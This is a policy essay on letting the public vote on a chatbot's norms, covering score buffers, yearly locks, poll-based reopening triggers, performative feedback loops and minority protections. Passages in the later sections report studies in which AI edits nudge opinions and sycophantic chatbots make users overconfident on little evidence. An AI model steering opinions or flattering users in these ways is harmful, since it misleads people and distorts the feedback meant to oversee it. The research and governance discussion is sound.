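Norms also affect one another. If a chatbot starts to give political opinions, the developer's rules on flattery and persuasion apply to those opinions too. Training a model on some subjects can also change its answers on others. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models, one on simulated feedback mostly from Democrats and the other on simulated feedback mostly from Republicans. They left one subject area at a time,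 such as foreign policy, out of the training and then tested the models on it. The pair from the Qwen family chose different answers on 39.8% of those questions, although some of that difference may be random variation in training. The political direction of the differences was less consistent in the other two model families. A developer that changes one norm should therefore test the model on subjects that the norm does not mention.

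Support for a norm can also change for good reasons. People might reasonably become less willing to hear a chatbot's political opinions after an election in which chatbots swayed voters. A rule that treated every shift in opinion as noise would suppress the information the developer is trying to collect.

### One norm under a complete rule

Suppose a developer lets the public decide what its chatbot does when a user asks for the chatbot's opinion on a contested political question. The developer recruits 1,000 people at random and asks them whether each of three versions of the norm would be acceptable. It uses their answers to other questions to sort them into two groups of equal size that usually disagree. Each version's score is one group's approval rate multiplied by the other's, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

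| Version of the norm | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out the main positions | 80% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Decline to answer | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Give its own view | 55% | 45% | 0.25 |

The highest score has a random error of about 0.02. The version that lays out the main positions wins, and an invented rule with six parts then governs it:

| Part | In this design | Earlier finding that supports it |
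|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Six weeks between the count and the day the norm takes effect; people can report errors but not add votes | FTSE Russell publishes provisional lists and takes queries before changing its indices |
| Buffer | A rival must lead by 0.06 to replace the standing version | Credit-rating agencies and index providers avoid many reversals by ignoring small gaps |
| Lock with an expiry date | One year | X's lock has no expiry date, so a wrong status can be permanent |
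| Scheduled re-scoring | A new random sample of 1,000 people every January, with the same questions | For the invented note, a quarterly average gave few flips, but only if its errors were independent |
| Reopening trigger | A fall in a monthly poll, or a relevant change in law or facts, leads to a new count | Change detection found a fall in support in about three readings |
| Published version history | The text, each group's approval, the date and the reason for every change | X's data on a note do not show how often its status changed |

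The waiting period has the weakest evidence. FTSE Russell checks its lists for errors in market data, which are easier to find than errors in a survey, and X has not published figures on whether its display delay prevents flips. The developer also needs these weeks to test the new version alongside its other norms.

If the developer skips a review, the norm should stay in force, because the chatbot still needs an instruction. The public history would mark the norm as expired.

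#### The size of the buffer

The gap between two versions' scores has a random error of about 0.03, so the buffer is twice that, or about 0.06. Suppose a rival has the same true support as the standing version. Without a buffer, the rival would score higher at half of the yearly reviews, and the norm would change every two years on average by chance alone. With the buffer, it would change about once in fifty years, or about once in seven if the true error were twice as large as the sample size implies, as in the study of election polls.

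The buffer favours the standing version. A rival truly ahead by 0.10 would win a given review about nine times in ten, but one ahead by 0.03 would win only about one time in seven. A norm could therefore stay in place for years even though the public slightly prefers an alternative.

#### Two years under the rule

The monthly poll needs about 170 people to keep the random error at 0.05. The developer keeps a CUSUM total like the one for the invented note, adding 40 × (0.55 − reading) each month. When the total reaches 5, the developer recruits a new sample of 1,000. This would detect a fall in support from 0.60 to 0.50 in about three months. If support stayed at 0.60, it would give a false alarm about once in 60 years.

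| Date | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | "Lay out the main positions" scores 0.60 | It takes effect in March and stays locked until the January review |
| January, year 2 | It scores 0.56, and a new rival, "lay out the positions, then give a view if the user insists", scores 0.59 | The lead of 0.03 is inside the buffer, so the norm stays |
| July to September, year 2 | The monthly polls give 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, and the total rises to 1.2, 3.6 and 5.6 | The trigger reopens the norm |
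| October, year 2 | In a new sample, the standing version scores 0.50 and the rival 0.61 | The rival takes effect in December, and a new lock begins |

If the developer had re-scored the norm continually with no buffer, the rival could have replaced it in January of the second year because of a lead that might have been due to chance.

The design needs about 3,000 respondents a year for one norm. For 200 norms, with each person rating ten, it would need about 60,000 people a year, sixty times as many as OpenAI surveyed in 2025. A developer would probably run monthly polls for a few disputed norms and rely on the yearly review for the rest.

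#### Keeping the losing versions

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a related process for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. They reject silent edits and want every provision to have a source that justifies it. Their constitution would mark a provision as contested if disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, comes from an identifiable group and concerns values rather than facts. It would then print the minority's wording next to the majority's. A scheduled review could later promote the minority wording or declare the matter settled.

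In the example, the history would keep "decline to answer" with its score of 0.36 and its supporters' reasons, so reviewers would already have an alternative to consider at the next review. The history would also show whether the same group loses every time, which Beltoft and colleagues see as a sign that other groups may have captured the process.

### When the model shapes the opinions that score it

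A norm, like a credit rating, can help bring about the result that seems to confirm it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this kind of loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

An organisation may keep retraining its model on data that the previous version influenced. The model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it influenced gives the same model again.

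Suppose a norm sets how readily the chatbot gives its own opinion, from 0 (never) to 1 (whenever a user asks). The developer surveys people each year and adopts the average level they prefer, but they get used to what the chatbot does:

average preferred level = 0.4 + 0.5 × present level

If the norm starts at 0.2, the next levels are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.73, and they approach 0.80. At 0.80, people prefer exactly what the chatbot does, so every later survey confirms the norm. If the chatbot had never given an opinion, people would have preferred 0.4. The developer would see perfect agreement with the public without knowing that the chatbot had doubled the level people prefer.

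The levels settle because people respond only partly to each change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, that means a change in the norm must move the average preference by less than the change itself.

Their paper also includes a case in which retraining never settles. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 each time the model is retrained. A norm could do the same if users tire of a chatbot that never gives its opinion but resent one that does. Each survey would then favour the version not in use. Larger samples would not help, because the alternation does not come from random error. A one-year lock would only slow it to one change a year.

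With a version history, the developer could see this pattern and try an intermediate version, such as giving a view only if the user insists. Gradual change also helps in theory. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a form of retraining that penalises large changes between versions.

Stability does not show that a norm is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point end up at the worst possible point.

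#### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this kind of loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI's answer. The AI learns from what people believe, but each person treats its answer as independent evidence. People therefore count their own earlier opinions twice and become overconfident. The AI learns from these overconfident beliefs and passes them on to everyone.

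The outcome depends on the number of people and AI systems together (N), on how much the AI trusts people (λ₁) and on how much people trust the AI (λ₂). The group settles on a false belief if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, this happens if both trust values are above 0.1, so that each side gives the other's claims more than a tenth of the weight they would otherwise deserve. Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the formula directly to millions of users, because people tend to give less weight to any one source as the group grows.

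They also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people discussed four topics from a Reddit forum and consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. After 200 rounds, their opinions on each topic had gathered near one end of the scale. This is limited evidence about real people, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also turned downward when the site switched to new versions of the models. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after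 new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early and say that other changes over time may explain it. People can also raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot without their opinions becoming less varied.

#### Can a survey separate the model's influence?

Comparing the chatbot's users with non-users would be only a rough test, because the two groups also differ in age, politics and interest in technology. A better test would give a randomly chosen group of users a different version of the norm for a year.

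Non-users may be influenced too, because they may read posts that a language model drafted or edited. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the original meaning, but the edits still nudged posts in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

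In their mathematical model of a social network, these small edits add up. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so that a post at 0.5 becomes 0.53. If people give 20% weight to their original opinion and 80% to the edited posts they read, the average opinion settles at about 0.59, a shift almost three times the size of the first edit. Real people also meet arguments and events that the model leaves out.

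The developer could instead give less weight to opinions that repeat the model's. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a similar idea on language models. In a simulated loop, people passed AI reports back to the models without adding new evidence. Training the models to discount this repetition cut three measures of error by 65% to 91% on average. Discounting repeated opinions would be much harder for a survey organisation, since few people know where their opinions came from.

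People's approval may also become stronger without better reasons. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) finds that a chatbot can make users very sure of a belief on little evidence by selecting examples that fit their existing view.

### Does a lock preserve mistakes about values?

A public vote in an earlier century might have produced norms that most people now find abhorrent. Today's majority presumably has blind spots too, and locking the norms it chose would build those blind spots into every conversation the AI system has.

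Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, make a mathematical version of this argument. They model people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and then pull them towards that learned picture. The values that would serve people best drift steadily, and people follow with a lag:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed of drift

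Here α is the strength of the AI's pull, λ is how fast the AI updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast people learn from the world around them. With the paper's standard values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the drift per step. It would be 20 times without the AI's pull and 100 times if α were 0.4.

A yearly lock is like a low λ, so Tomašev and colleagues' model supports frequent re-scoring. Qiu and colleagues' model supports less frequent re-scoring, because an AI that learns more strongly from its users is more likely to fix them on a false belief. The results differ because Tomašev and colleagues assume that the best values keep changing and that people learn about them independently, while Qiu and colleagues assume that the truth is fixed and that people may mistake their own views, repeated by the AI, for new evidence. How often to re-score the norm on political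 opinions therefore depends on how much people learn about chatbots from sources other than chatbots.

Both models imply that an AI does less damage when it influences its users less. This gives the developer a reason to prefer that the AI lay out the positions instead of giving an opinion, though raters may not consider that reason when they judge a single answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues' results are a reminder that a summary can also be slanted.

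The lock expires after a year, and the trigger can reopen it sooner, which helps correct mistakes that the public comes to recognise. This helps less if the chatbot's influence keeps the public from recognising them, or if the better version leads by less than the buffer. The developer could shrink the buffer as a norm ages, for example from 0.06 to 0.03 after four years, so that a smaller lead is enough to change it, but this would also cause more accidental changes.

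Tomašev and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which the AI reduces its influence on users when they fall behind a changing world. In a simulation, this helps people adapt after a sudden shock. But the method needs a measure of how far people are from the values that would serve them best, and no developer has one. The researchers also warn that rapid adjustment may cause oscillation.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should consider how AI changes people's preferences, as well as satisfying the ones people have now. They want changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. A developer could apply this by inviting back some of last year's respondents, showing them their old answers and asking why they had changed their minds.

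### Does re-scoring follow fashion, or whoever turns up?

Frequent re-scoring, however, could let a scandal in the week of the survey change a norm for a year, and an open vote would favour organised groups.

A score that multiplies two groups' approval rates gives some protection against fashion. If a wave of enthusiasm raised group A's approval of "give its own view" from 55% to 90%, while group B's fell from 45% to 40%, the score would rise only from 0.25 to 0.36. The score would not protect against a fashion that affected both groups. To check whether such a fashion lasts, the developer could repeat the survey after six months and change the norm only if the rival still leads. Credit-rating agencies also wait to see whether a change lasts, and they sometimes react too late.

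Recruiting a sample is a better response than any weighting of volunteers to the complaint that ratings reflect whoever turns up. Feedback from a model's own users is a particular problem because people choose models partly by politics. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. In their own tests, models with separate audiences gave different answers to 31.9% of the questions, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the same pooled feedback. They ran this test once, on a single small model with simulated users, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

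A random sample can rate norms, but someone has to propose them. Beltoft and colleagues simulated an open process in which 1,000 citizens propose provisions and a committee of 50, half of them developers, decides. In one attack, bad citizens try to capture the constitution by proposing harmful provisions. In the other, they flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. The process counted as robust if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It met this standard with up to 55% bad citizens under the first attack and 80% under the second.

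The result depends heavily on the assumption that no developer is malicious. When at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held three quarters of the seats, 58% if they held half and zero if they held a quarter. The simulation tests how well trusted members can protect a committee, but a company's own staff may not be neutral about its norms.

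Flooding caused harm mainly by delaying proposals. It left an average of 2,737 items waiting, and only 40% of harmless proposals got into the constitution. Even with no bad citizens, 465 items were waiting at the end. Under a yearly review, the developer could limit each norm to a few rivals, chosen by a smaller random panel, so that nobody could block the process by sending in thousands of proposals.

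### Should protections for minorities be harder to change?

A chatbot that lays out the main positions on a political question needs a rule about which positions to present as reasonable. One possible rule is that it never presents denying a religious minority equal legal rights as a reasonable option. A majority could vote to remove that protection, and the minority's objection would barely affect the score.

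Suppose the minority makes up 4% of each group, and at first its members approve of a norm as often as everyone else. If they all turn against it, approval falls from 80% to 77% in group A and from 75% to 72% in group B, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.55. A rival norm scoring 0.60 would still not lead by enough to replace it.

Beltoft and colleagues argue for treating commitments based on human rights and democratic values as relatively fixed, while leaving working rules and matters of context open to revision. Their approach combines two views from American constitutional law. Originalists hold that a constitution's meaning is fixed when people adopt it, and living constitutionalists hold that it must respond to changing circumstances and values. Beltoft and colleagues leave open how high the threshold for a fundamental revision should be.

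In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. Permanent commitments are also difficult because people disagree about the protections themselves. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the two groups in a Polis deliberation on AI principles disagreed strongly about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Fixing either answer permanently would take one group's side.

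Beltoft and colleagues' simulation also shows a risk of entrenchment. A fifth of the provisions that the committee settles become core provisions, which nobody can contest again. If a harmful provision becomes a core provision, the process cannot correct it.

There is still a good reason to make protections harder to weaken than style rules are to change. A poor choice about tone bothers many people slightly, and users can often change it for themselves. Losing a protection can seriously harm a few people who cannot outvote the rest. Jefferson's argument supports a long expiry date rather than an easy vote to change the rule. The developer could lock a protection for five years instead of one and recruit an extra 300 people from the affected minority. It could then weaken the protection only if a majority of them agreed, but strengthen it under the ordinary rule.

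This gives a small group a veto, and the developer would have to decide which groups get one. Two minorities may want opposite things, as when a religious group and a sexual minority disagree about how a chatbot should discuss marriage. Törnberg and colleagues ask when minority claims should be protected from majority preferences in pooled feedback. They do not answer the question, but argue that the decision should not depend on market share or on which users give the most feedback.

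Even the norm on whether a chatbot gives its own political opinions is hard to classify. It looks like a matter of style, but it is also a question of political power if those opinions sway millions of users. The developer would have to classify the norm before the first vote, and that choice would determine how easily the public could change it.
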